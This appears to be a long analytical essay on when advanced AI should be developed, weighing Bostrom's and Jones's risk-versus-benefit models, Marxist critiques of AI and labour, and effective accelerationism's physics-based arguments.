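- Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their illnesses but did nothing about ageing, they might gain ten years each, while the average person alive today has about 40 years to lose. The figure would then fall below 0.2 points. If AI also ended ageing, the old would lose as much as the young by dying too soon, and it would return to 0.7.
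- Counting the roughly 130 million children born each year, for the next century only, lowers it to about 0.3 points.
- If the disaster would kill half of humanity and spare the rest, it doubles to about 1.5 points.

Even if new treatments took ten years to reach everyone, the deaths they could prevent would still end a year later if AI were delayed by a year.

The size of the risk matters much more. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, it lowers a 50 percent risk by five percentage points. That saves 410 million lives on average, against 60 million lost by waiting. If the risk is 5 percent, the year removes half a point and saves 41 million, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. Lives saved and lost are equal at a risk of about 7 percent. If the risk is below 0.7 percent, waiting a year would lose more lives than it saved even if the work removed all the risk.

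Nobody can measure this risk directly. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could. A takeover might leave many people alive, so his estimate isn't exactly the risk used in the calculation, but it is far above the threshold. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, might put the risk near zero. The two could agree on everything else in the calculation and still want opposite policies.

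### Bostrom's 2026 paper

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the calculation for living people in more detail. He compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He puts people's average remaining life at 40 years without superintelligence. With superintelligence, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

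If launching now carries a probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

These limits apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching, and few people want never. Bostrom himself notes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. His more useful model asks how long to wait. Waiting makes sense while the yearly fall in risk is worth more than the lives lost in that year, which is the break-even sum repeated every year. The best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

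(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If that work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the launch should come when the risk reaches about 19 percent, however high it was at the start. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk at the start | Safety work removes 1% of risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
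|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast progress on safety shortens the wait because the work is soon done. Waiting can be pointless when progress is very slow, because people die in the meantime and the risk hardly changes.

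The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year so that people have an average of 40 years left to live, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. With the actual rate of 0.7 percent, the 9.4-year wait in the table becomes about 20 years. The correct wait is somewhere between the two, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

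Bostrom then adds refinements, most of which change the answer modestly. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year lengthens the same 9.4-year wait to about 11 years. If life after superintelligence would also be much better than life today, the best launch date usually moves earlier. He thinks safety research will go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study the real thing, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should also be shorter if the system keeps passing safety tests and longer if it keeps failing them.

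He would prefer the leading developer to use its own lead for this pause, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban might exempt the military or become permanent, for example, and if computing hardware kept improving during the ban, development might jump forward when the ban ended. But he concedes that the leader is now only a few months ahead, and many of his scenarios call for a longer pause.

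Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he mentions that he is 58 and wonders whether AI will let him reach 65. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch, but he acknowledges that people may judge the risks differently and care about those who come after them.

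Häggström has a point, since many of Bostrom's scenarios favour reaching superintelligence sooner than we would on the present course. But if we use Christiano's 50 percent risk estimate and assume safety work removes 10 percent of the risk a year, the formula gives a wait of at least nine years, which few accelerationists would accept. The calculation supports speed mainly for people who already think the risk is low or that research cannot reduce it.

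*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out future generations, which dominated Bostrom's calculation in 2003. In a preface to the LessWrong version, he says he had planned to analyse the timing that minimises extinction risk but set that analysis aside, and he advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers. One critic in the discussion of the paper expected people to quote it as a general case for acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more complex view.

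### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists usually ask instead how much risk is worth taking for more consumption. Charles Jones of Stanford set out a simple model in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). While society uses AI, everyone's consumption grows by 10 percent a year and there is a 1 percent chance each year that AI kills everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained.

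Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, roughly the American figure. The 1 percent risk of death from using AI for another year is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain from growth, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

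How long society should use AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. Society should then use AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as they did at the start, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the benefits of consumption have an upper limit. Society should then stop after about four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk of extinction is about 4 percent.

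Doubling the growth rate to 20 percent would extend the second period only to about five and a half years. If the yearly risk doubled to 2 percent, the best choice would be not to use AI at all, whatever the value of γ, because each year of use would bring a loss equivalent to 12 percent of consumption and a gain of only 10 percent.

Longer lives change the result because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. With γ at 2, even unlimited consumption would not justify a one-time extinction risk above one in seven. But suppose AI halved the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, and people discounted the future by 1 percent a year. The future would then be worth a third more to them, enough to justify a one-time risk of 25 percent without any extra consumption. Bostrom, summarising Jones's paper, says that lower mortality greatly raises the risk society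 should tolerate. The accelerationist case therefore depends more on promises about medicine than on promises about growth.

Jones assumes that using AI for longer means more risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in "Existential Risk and Growth" (2020) that faster growth could lower total risk, and developed the argument further with the economist Philip Trammell. They describe a dangerous period in which humanity can build weapons that could destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. As people grow richer, they value survival more and spend more on it, so faster growth gets them through the dangerous period sooner.

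If that period takes 50 years at the present pace, with a 0.2 percent risk of extinction each year, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. If growth were twice as fast, the period would last 25 years and the total risk would be about 4.9 percent.

Faster progress can reduce dangers that last as long as a certain situation does, such as a stand-off between nuclear powers. Bostrom calls these "state risks". He uses "step risk" for the danger of taking a particular step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Going faster doesn't reduce a step risk, and may increase it by leaving less time to prepare. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the main danger can therefore accept Aschenbrenner and Trammell's reasoning about growth in general and still want AI to slow down. Their argument also depends on governments spending the new wealth on safety in time, and a country that pays for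 safety shares the benefit with every country that doesn't.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the background dangers of waiting against the danger of launching AGI. Binder was surprised how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk, which is a reason to worry about leaving the choice to a few executives.

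### Fukuyama's objection

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued against expecting all this growth in *AI Can't Deal With the Real World*, published in Persuasion in September 2026. He had heard an engineer from OpenAI predict that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10, 15 or even 20 percent a year and bring clean water to every city in the developing world. Fukuyama, who has taught cases on water supply in Hyderabad and Dhaka for the past decade, replied that engineers already know how to design and build a good water system. In an October 2025 column, *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he had argued that intelligence is only one of many inputs to growth.

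A water system also needs pipes, money and a government that can charge for water and dig up streets, none of which a better plan provides. Materials can also run short for political reasons. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) reports that shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February, and that a long closure could slow data centre construction.

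The effect on growth can be large. Suppose AI made half of what people buy almost free but did nothing for the other half, which might include housing, energy and care. If people want the two halves in fixed proportions, total output can at most double. At 15 percent growth a year, output would reach that limit in about five years, and the boom would then end.

Some growth enthusiasts agree. James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, discusses a scenario called AI 2040 in *FP! Week In Review #41*. In the scenario, the economy grows by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. Pethokoukis takes superintelligence seriously but thinks the scenario's economics don't work, and he expects an intense public backlash. He notes that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs.

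Annual growth of 10 percent is easier to defend than 100 percent. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades, despite many political and material obstacles. But China was largely copying and installing technology that richer countries already had, which an economy at the frontier can't do. AI might remove some obstacles, for instance by running robots that lay pipes, but the digging would still need permission.

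If AI raised growth by 5 percent a year instead of 10 and the risk stayed at 1 percent, Jones's model would imply that society should never start, because each year would cost 6 percent of consumption and add only 5 percent. Fukuyama's objection weakens Bostrom's calculation less, which depends on longer lives. Medicine faces a constraint like the water problem, however, because new drugs need trials, factories and clinics.

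### Who receives the gains

Bostrom says that questions about who benefits and how fall outside the scope of his paper. Jones assumes that everyone has the same rising consumption. Both are reasonable simplifications, but they leave out how the gains are distributed, which is the first thing left-wing critics ask about.

The omission affects Bostrom's conclusions. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from speed, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should launch sooner. That argument holds only if they get the new treatments. In his go/no-go model, a person who doesn't get them has 40 years left either without a launch or after a successful one. Launching is worthwhile for her only if (1 − x) × 40 is greater than 40, which is impossible at any level of risk.

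Something similar happened with HIV drugs. From 1996, drug combinations made HIV a manageable illness in rich countries, at a price of more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer, Cipla, offered a version for about a dollar a day, but by the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking the drugs, out of several million who needed treatment. Patents and a lack of public money, more than the cost of making the drugs, kept them from patients for years, until campaigners and governments overcame the patent and funding problems.

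Growth raises the same problem. If AI doubled average consumption but all the increase went to the owners of the models, most people would take on Jones's yearly risk for no extra income, and some would lose their wages. The owners would benefit less than the totals suggest, because extra consumption is worth less to people who are already rich. A tax that shared out the gains could therefore justify more risk than the same growth without one, so people who want faster AI development have a reason to care who owns it.

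## Marxist theories of AI, 2019 to 2026

Marxist writers start from who owns AI, a question Bostrom and Jones leave aside when they ask when it should arrive. They treat an AI system as a machine that companies build or buy to make a profit, and ask how it affects the companies' need for workers. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff argue that AI makes capital less and less dependent on workers, and that sufficiently advanced AI might let capital do without them.

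### AI as infrastructure

Dyer-Witheford and two other media scholars disagreed with much of the left about AI, as Khreiche (2020) explains in *Book Review*. Some critics, such as Astra Taylor in "The Automation Charade" (2018), play AI down by pointing to the people who still do the work behind supposedly automatic services. Left accelerationists such as Srnicek and Williams have high hopes for AI and expect to take it over. Dyer-Witheford and his colleagues think Taylor underrates what AI can do and the accelerationists underrate how thoroughly capitalism has shaped it.

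Dyer-Witheford and colleagues suggest that AI will become part of the infrastructure. Marx used the term "general conditions of production" for things like railways, which almost every business relies on whether or not it owns any. If AI becomes such a condition, a bakery that has never bought an AI product will still depend on AI whenever its bank decides on a loan or its supplier plans a delivery. The few companies that own the leading models would then be in the position railway companies once held. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues are also suspicious of "open" AI. A company that gives software away gets unpaid improvements from outside programmers, finds people to hire, and draws customers to the services it does charge for. That is a reason to doubt Zuckerberg's view that broad access spreads power, though users still gain something from a model they can run on their own computers.

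In Justie's interview *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford says he expects a "slow tsunami" rather than sudden mass unemployment, in which waves of job losses accompany recessions and financial crises. Between waves, a truck driver might ride along with a convoy of self-driving vehicles, and a few call-centre staff might handle what the software can't. He says capital once drove people off the land and into factories and is now gradually pushing them out, like the early history of capitalism running backwards. He worries most that people who keep their jobs will lose the power to stop production, so he wants them to refuse the technology now, through strikes, protests by technology workers and campaigns against surveillance.

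Automation doesn't always weaken the workers who remain. Shipping containers eliminated most dock work after the 1960s, but the remaining dockers can close a whole port. In October 2024 a three-day strike on the American East and Gulf coasts won them a pay rise of 62 percent over six years. The driver in the convoy would have similar power if the trucks couldn't run without him. Dyer-Witheford's fear applies better to call-centre staff, whose employer can rely on the software alone for a few days.

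### Can a machine create value?

Orthodox Marxists hold that a data centre, like any other machine, only passes its own value on to what it produces. If it costs $1 billion and lasts five years, it adds $200 million a year to the value of its output, however capable its software. Its owner may earn more than that, but on this view the extra comes from human labour somewhere in the economy.

In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, Wright (2021) defends the claim in the title against a difficult objection. He imagines a taxi company that hides its driver in a box, then replaces the driver with a robot that does the same job and costs as much to run as the driver's wage. Fares, costs and profits stay the same. If the driver's labour was the source of the company's profit, it is hard to see why the robot's work isn't.

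Wright rejects most of the usual Marxist replies. Some Marxists define value as a relation between people, but this only repeats the theory. Others say that only workers can strike, but profit also stops when machines break down. People do make the machines, but they have always used earlier machines to do so.

In his own reply, Wright supposes that customers later start wanting restaurant meals delivered. Human drivers notice and begin to carry food, while the robots go on carrying passengers. Wright thinks people can find ways to work harder or better in any job, whereas a machine has only the abilities its designers gave it. He concludes that labour causes changes in profit, and says this is what Marx's theory is about.

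This saves the theory by narrowing it. Marx also wanted to explain why there is any profit at all, and in his account a driver who never has a new idea still produces surplus value every day. Wright's reply also depends on what machines could do in 2021. If AI is now speeding up the development of better AI, as METR estimated it was at Anthropic, then machines are already contributing to the kind of improvement that he credits to people alone. Wright allows for this, since he expects future machines to notice new markets too. He calls such machines "hybrid capital", which could produce surplus value until it became obsolete.

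Another difficulty is that the arithmetic alone can't show that labour is special, because other goods can also serve as the yardstick. The imaginary farm turns 40 sacks of seed and 40 sacks of wages into 100 sacks of grain. A Marxist would say that the workers add more than they receive in wages. But someone could equally count in grain. Eighty sacks go in and 100 come out, so each sack yields a sack and a quarter, and grain appears to be the source of profit. The American economist John Roemer proved a general version of this result in 1982.

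Dyer-Witheford and colleagues think Marx's reasons for treating human labour as special may not survive general AI, which could do almost any work a person can. Marx wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he imagines the building before he makes it. They challenge this with research on animals and with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that experts found creative. If a machine could imagine, plan, learn and adapt as people do, Marxists would need another reason to deny that it can create value.

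Marx's definitions in *Capital* imply that even a very capable AI creates no value unless it is free to sell its work. In his account, a worker owns her ability to work and sells it for a limited time. A company that owns an AI system outright is closer to a slaveholder, and Marx classed the price of a slave as fixed capital, like the price of a machine. But this argument makes value depend on legal status, and it doesn't explain the owner's profit, such as the large profits slave plantations made from cotton.

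### What each answer means for profit

In *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (Jacobin, 2026), the economist Branko Milanovic works out what the orthodox view implies. If an economy spent 98 on machines and materials for every 2 on wages, and surplus value equalled wages, the rate of profit would be 2 percent. If surplus value were five times wages, the rate would still be only 10 percent. With no workers there would be no surplus value and no profit, so capitalists would stop investing.

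A highly automated company can still be very profitable in Marx's theory, because competition spreads surplus value across industries in proportion to the capital invested. For example, an AI industry might spend 90 on machines and 10 on wages, while a care industry spends 50 on each. If surplus value equals wages, the AI industry produces 10 and the care industry produces 50. Because each invested 100, they split the total of 60 equally, so the AI industry receives 20 that care workers produced. This works only as long as other industries employ many people, because if they automate too, there is less surplus value to share.

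The argument that full automation ends profit has a gap. Suppose self-repairing robots replace all the workers on the imaginary farm. The owner puts in 40 sacks of seed, harvests 100 and keeps 60, a profit of 150 percent. Measured in labour, the seed and the harvest are both worth nothing, so the rate of profit is zero divided by zero. Milanovic's conclusion holds only if machines and materials keep their value while labour disappears, but they would lose it too once other machines made them. A Marxist could reply that grain isn't profit until somebody buys it, and people without wages can't. But the owners could still trade with one another, exchanging grain for energy or land.

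*Inhuman Power*, by Dyer-Witheford and colleagues, argues that capitalism could carry on with machines as its workforce, and that humanity might become "outdated hardware". In orthodox Marxist theory, workers keep some power because capitalists who got rid of them all would destroy the source of their own profits. If the book is right, workers could lose that power, which helps to explain why Dyer-Witheford wants resistance now.

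Other Marxists apply the theory of the falling rate of profit to the present. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, Timcke (2026) interprets the AI investment boom as a response to weak profits elsewhere. As evidence he cites heavier spending on equipment, uncertain returns, company valuations far ahead of current profits, and a reliance on credit and new shares to cover losses. The same signs would also appear in the early years of a technology that later paid off. In the 1840s, many British investors lost their money on railway shares priced higher than profits justified, but the railways went on to transform the economy.

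### Labour as the model for AI

In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Pasquinelli argues that the real model for neural networks, the systems behind today's AI, is the way people divide up work, not the brain they are named after. He restated the argument in a November 2025 lecture, *Vectors for Workers* (2026).

In his account, employers break a job into simple steps that they can measure and price, and engineers then build machines that carry out the steps. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous mathematical tables and organised the work like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and dozens of people with little training did the sums. A table of squares shows how this was possible. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and the gaps grow by 2 each time. The next gap is therefore 9 and the next square is 25, so anyone who can add can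 continue the table. Babbage saw that a machine could do the adding and designed his Difference Engine, a forerunner of the computer.

Pasquinelli finds a similar pattern in the Perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s. Rosenblatt, a psychologist, adapted statistical methods that his profession used to analyse mental test results. Large language models extend the pattern to nearly all work that leaves a written record. Pasquinelli calls this "the automation of automation", because one model can learn many tasks without an engineer designing a new machine for each.

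The early history of computing supports Pasquinelli better than the history of neural networks does. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described the first artificial neurons in 1943, were openly modelling the brain, and Pasquinelli says only that Rosenblatt did more than imitate biology. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself and used no records of human games. Language models fit the thesis better, but they learn mostly from finished work. A contract in the training data, for example, doesn't show who drafted or checked it or what each person earned.

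Pasquinelli also argues that automation comes where labour is expensive and workers resist. He suggests that companies are developing AI partly to neutralise global protest movements and information workers. Labour costs seem to explain the development of AI better than resistance does. Programmers were among the first workers whose tasks AI took over on a large scale, and in the United States they are well paid but rarely belong to unions.

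He expects AI to replace workers, new tasks to create other jobs, and profits to recover until AI has saturated the market, so the rate of profit won't fall steadily to zero. He also thinks automation will always need fresh human work, citing "model collapse", the loss of quality that researchers observed when they trained models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that the loss largely disappears if developers keep the original human data and add the machine-made text to it. Developers also train models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. Both points weaken the idea that AI must keep drawing on new human writing.

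### The people who label the data

AI companies also depend on workers, usually paid through contractors, to prepare data and check results. About 49,000 people working through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled the pictures in ImageNet, the dataset behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition.

James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant describe data annotation and content moderation in *Feeding the Machine* (2024). An annotator in Uganda marks signs of inattention in footage of drivers for a little over a dollar an hour. A content moderator in Nairobi has to review a post every 55 seconds. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyans who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50. Sama said that the higher figure also covered its buildings, managers and other costs.

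In 2025, the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, published a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Equidem, a labour-rights organisation, published a study the same year based on interviews with 113 labellers and moderators in countries including Kenya, Ghana and Colombia. It recorded more than 60 cases of serious psychological harm.

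These samples are small, and campaigners chose them. There is no register of data workers to draw a random sample from, and confidentiality agreements discourage workers from talking. The studies show that bad conditions exist in several countries, but not how common they are. Pay also varies widely. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, said in 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average.

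*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* adds that this work is concentrated in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich countries capture the value. But low pay for labelling explains only a little of that value. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, or 16,000 hours at $12.50. Paying the workers $20 an hour instead of $2 would have added less than $300,000 to the cost of the product. Its next version cost more than $100 million to train, according to Altman. The companies could therefore afford to pay labellers much more, but the labellers have little bargaining power.

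The position of AI workers may weaken. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues warn that data cleaners and data scientists alike may be "working themselves out of a job". In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers on most of the tasks tested, at about a thirtieth of the cost. That leaves people with the harder, better-paid work and the job of checking disturbing material.

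### Profit or rent

Some writers on the left think the largest technology companies have left capitalism behind. The French economist Cédric Durand argued in *Techno-féodalisme* (2020) that these companies depend on rent, which is income from controlling something that others need and cannot easily reproduce. He compares their control of data, software and patents to feudal lords' control of land. Yanis Varoufakis, a former finance minister of Greece, went further in *Technofeudalism* (2023). He argues that Amazon isn't really a market, because its software decides which sellers each buyer sees and it takes a cut of every sale. He calls people who post and click for nothing its "cloud serfs".

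Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, had already replied to Durand and others in a 2022 essay in *New Left Review*. He points out that Google employs engineers, spends heavily on research and sells a service to advertisers, as a capitalist firm does. He adds that capitalists have always taken things without paying for them, from common land to colonial resources, so taking data for free doesn't prove that capitalism is over.

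The AI race supports Morozov on this point. A feudal lord could live on his tenants' dues for decades without improving his estate, but AI developers keep building data centres because they expect a rival to overtake them if they stop. Durand and Varoufakis are more convincing where customers cannot easily leave. Apple has charged most large app developers 30 percent of each sale, and developers who want to reach iPhone users have had few ways to avoid paying it.

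Pasquinelli describes the AI business as an unstable form of monopoly rent. If one model handles an office's paperwork for $10,000 a month less than the next best model, its owner can charge up to $10,000 a month extra. This extra income is like the rent on the best field in a district if no rival ever catches up. If rivals catch up within months, it is more like the extra profit of Marx's manufacturer, who doubled his output before his competitors did. Bostrom puts the leading developer only a few months ahead, which makes the income from models look more like the manufacturer's profit. The advantage in data centres may last longer, because a newcomer needs billions of dollars to build them.

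Srnicek similarly argued in a 2020 essay that critics paid too much attention to data and too little to computing power and scarce expert labour. His book *Silicon Empires* (2025) is about the struggle between companies and between states for control of AI. He had moved some way from the 2013 manifesto, which aimed to repurpose capitalism's technology. If control of AI depends on data centres, a left-wing government with a copy of a model would still need somewhere to run it.

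### Growth as the cause

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, a paper by post-growth economists, argues that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth will learn to pursue growth too, even at people's expense. Greater efficiency would not prevent this, since firms that save energy on each product usually make more products. The paper calls for AI to meet everyone's basic needs within environmental limits instead of maximising any one quantity. Its proposals include caps on data centres' energy use, non-profit and collectively owned laboratories, and an international research body like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

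They also compared job satisfaction in 417 occupations with estimates of how easily machines could do each job. Estimates from 2013 suggested that automation mostly threatened jobs people disliked. That pattern weakened or reversed with estimates from 2023, after language models had arrived. These estimates measure which tasks machines could do, but employers may have reasons not to use machines for them.

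The link from economic growth to an AI system's goals is the weakest step in the argument. Developers train models to predict text and satisfy human judges, not to raise GDP. Competition for profit can still lead a company to cut corners on safety, but changing the company's legal form may not prevent this. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a profit-seeking arm four years later to raise money for computing. Public ownership might not end the competition either. The Soviet Union had no private shareholders, yet it pursued growth and built nuclear weapons as fast as it could.

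### Objections from mainstream economics

Most economists rejected the labour theory of value long ago. Since the 1870s they have explained prices by what buyers will pay and what producers must spend, and labour is only one of those costs. The sharpest objection is that Marx's labour values are unnecessary, because one can calculate prices and the rate of profit from the wage and the amounts of labour, machines and materials that each industry uses. Paul Samuelson joked in 1971 that Marxists turn values into prices by writing down one set of figures, erasing it and writing in the other.

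Marxists can defend their concerns about AI without the labour theory of value. Roemer argued that exploitation comes from unequal ownership, however value is measured. If a few people own the machines and everyone else must work on their terms, the owners gain at the others' expense. On this view, Marxists need not settle whether a robot taxi creates value, since they can ask who owns it. But without the theory they lose the prediction that automation will destroy profit, and with it any guarantee that capitalism will end itself.

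Mainstream economists also doubt that AI companies will keep most of the gains. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. AI prices so far seem to follow a similar pattern. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025 that the price of using a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT had fallen in about two years from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (the word fragments companies charge for).

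Marx expected employers to take the benefit of falling prices by paying lower wages, but the rise in real wages since his day fits Nordhaus's estimate better. But that estimate is an average, so it doesn't show who loses. In the hypothetical office model example, competition might pass most of the $500 million on to the clients' customers. A dismissed clerk might save a few hundred dollars a year as one of those customers, but she would have lost a $50,000 salary.

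## Effective accelerationism and techno-optimism since 2022

Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create also appeals to people who want AI to develop faster. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) concludes from it that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". He argues for faster development mostly on economic grounds, but the first name on his list of "patron saints" is @BasedBeffJezos, the pseudonym of a physicist whose argument starts from thermodynamics.

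### A movement from Twitter

In May 2022 Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, and three other pseudonymous Twitter users launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a newsletter. The name is a jab at effective altruism. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history of the movement in The New Atlantis, reports that Verdon admitted his announcement was partly a "shitpost", a joke meant to provoke. Investors and founders including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan then added "e/acc" to their online profiles.

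The movement grew in 2023, after leading AI researchers signed public warnings about AI. Its supporters found it strange that engineers feared their own work before it had done much harm, and called such people "decels", short for "decelerationists". They did not reject all safety research. Bayeslord, another founder, wrote that "we think reliability engineering is valuable work", though he also wanted the "apocalyptoids" to lose.

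Forbes identified Verdon in December 2023, with the help of a university laboratory that compared recordings of his voice. By then he was running Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips.

### From heat to capitalism

Verdon published his reasoning in July 2022 as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of the energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
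2. Life began this way. Living things reproduce because more of them use up energy faster, and evolution is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence does the same job on a shorter timescale, by finding patterns that help a living thing get resources.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
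5. Such a system adapts by trying many things at once. Regulation makes people and companies behave more alike, which reduces the variance the system needs.
6. People should therefore speed the process up, and they should not mind whether the minds it produces are biological.

Verdon acknowledges that the idea of capitalism as an intelligence comes from Nick Land. Unlike Land, he expects the process to produce a greater civilisation that people have reason to want.

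### What England's physics shows

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, calculated the minimum heat a living thing must give off when it copies itself. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to run backwards. A bacterium that has divided almost never turns back into one bacterium and some food, so its division must give off some heat. The minimum depends on how fast the cell divides and how long its parts last. *E. coli* can divide in 20 minutes, while the bonds in its proteins would take about 600 years to break on their own. England found that *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum when it divides.

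He made the same calculation for molecules. An RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour must give off at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts far longer and would have to give off at least 16, so it could not copy itself that way at that speed.

These results set a minimum for the heat that reproduction gives off. They don't imply that giving off more heat helps an organism reproduce, and England found it remarkable that the bacterium wasted so little energy. Verdon calls faster conversion of energy into entropy "more optimal". *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* explains why a biologist could defend either view. A species can have more energy left for growth by wasting less, or by taking in enough extra to make up for the waste.

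England and two colleagues later made the argument for dissipative adaptation in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014). It describes particles that can settle into many arrangements separated by energy barriers, while light or shaking keeps adding energy. Particles that absorb a burst of energy can cross a high barrier. If they then give the energy off as heat, they no longer have enough to cross back. Over time they collect in arrangements that look well suited to the light or shaking. A later simulation by England's group supports the idea, since particles under a regular push formed structures that resonated with the push.

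The mathematics compares a change with its own reversal. A change that gives off heat Q at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same change run backwards, where k is a constant. A change that gives off 5kT of heat is therefore about 148 times as likely as its reversal, and one that gives off 2kT is about 7 times as likely. But the first change can still be rarer than the second. The first might happen once a second and its reversal once every 148 seconds, while the second happens 1,000 times a second and its reversal about 135 times. Most of the particles would then follow the path that gives off less heat. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes this point and calls the link between the mathematics and dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial". England was also cautious, and a comment on the LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*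 quotes his 2015 remark that dissipative adaptation should seem "too simple an idea to be true".

Verdon goes beyond the physics when he writes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. England's argument also does not involve self-replication, natural selection or companies, so Verdon's claims about evolution and capitalism need separate evidence.

Verdon also changes what he is measuring, beginning with matter that turns energy into entropy and ending with civilisations that turn energy into "utility". A gas explosion and a power station can produce the same entropy from the same gas, but only the power station can keep a hospital running. Measured by entropy, the two are equally good, and measuring them by usefulness requires a definition of "useful" that thermodynamics doesn't provide.

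### Fisher's theorem

Verdon's argument against regulation relies on a theorem that the geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In Verdon's version, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

In a population of 1,000 bacteria, half have a fitness of 1.0, so each leaves one descendant, and half have a fitness of 1.2. The mean is 1.10. The next generation has 500 of the first kind and 600 of the second, and the mean rises to about 1.109. The formula gives the same increase, because the variance of 0.01 divided by the mean of 1.10 is about 0.009. If all the bacteria had been alike, the mean would not have changed.

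This supports Verdon's claim that an adaptive system eventually beats a static one. If a planner replaced the mixture with uniform bacteria of fitness 1.15, the uniform population would start ahead, but the mixed population would overtake it after seven generations.

In the theorem, however, fitness measures only the number of descendants, not welfare. If antibiotic-resistant bacteria are fitter, a rise in mean fitness is bad for patients. Similarly, a company may outgrow its rivals because its app is more useful or because it is harder to stop using.

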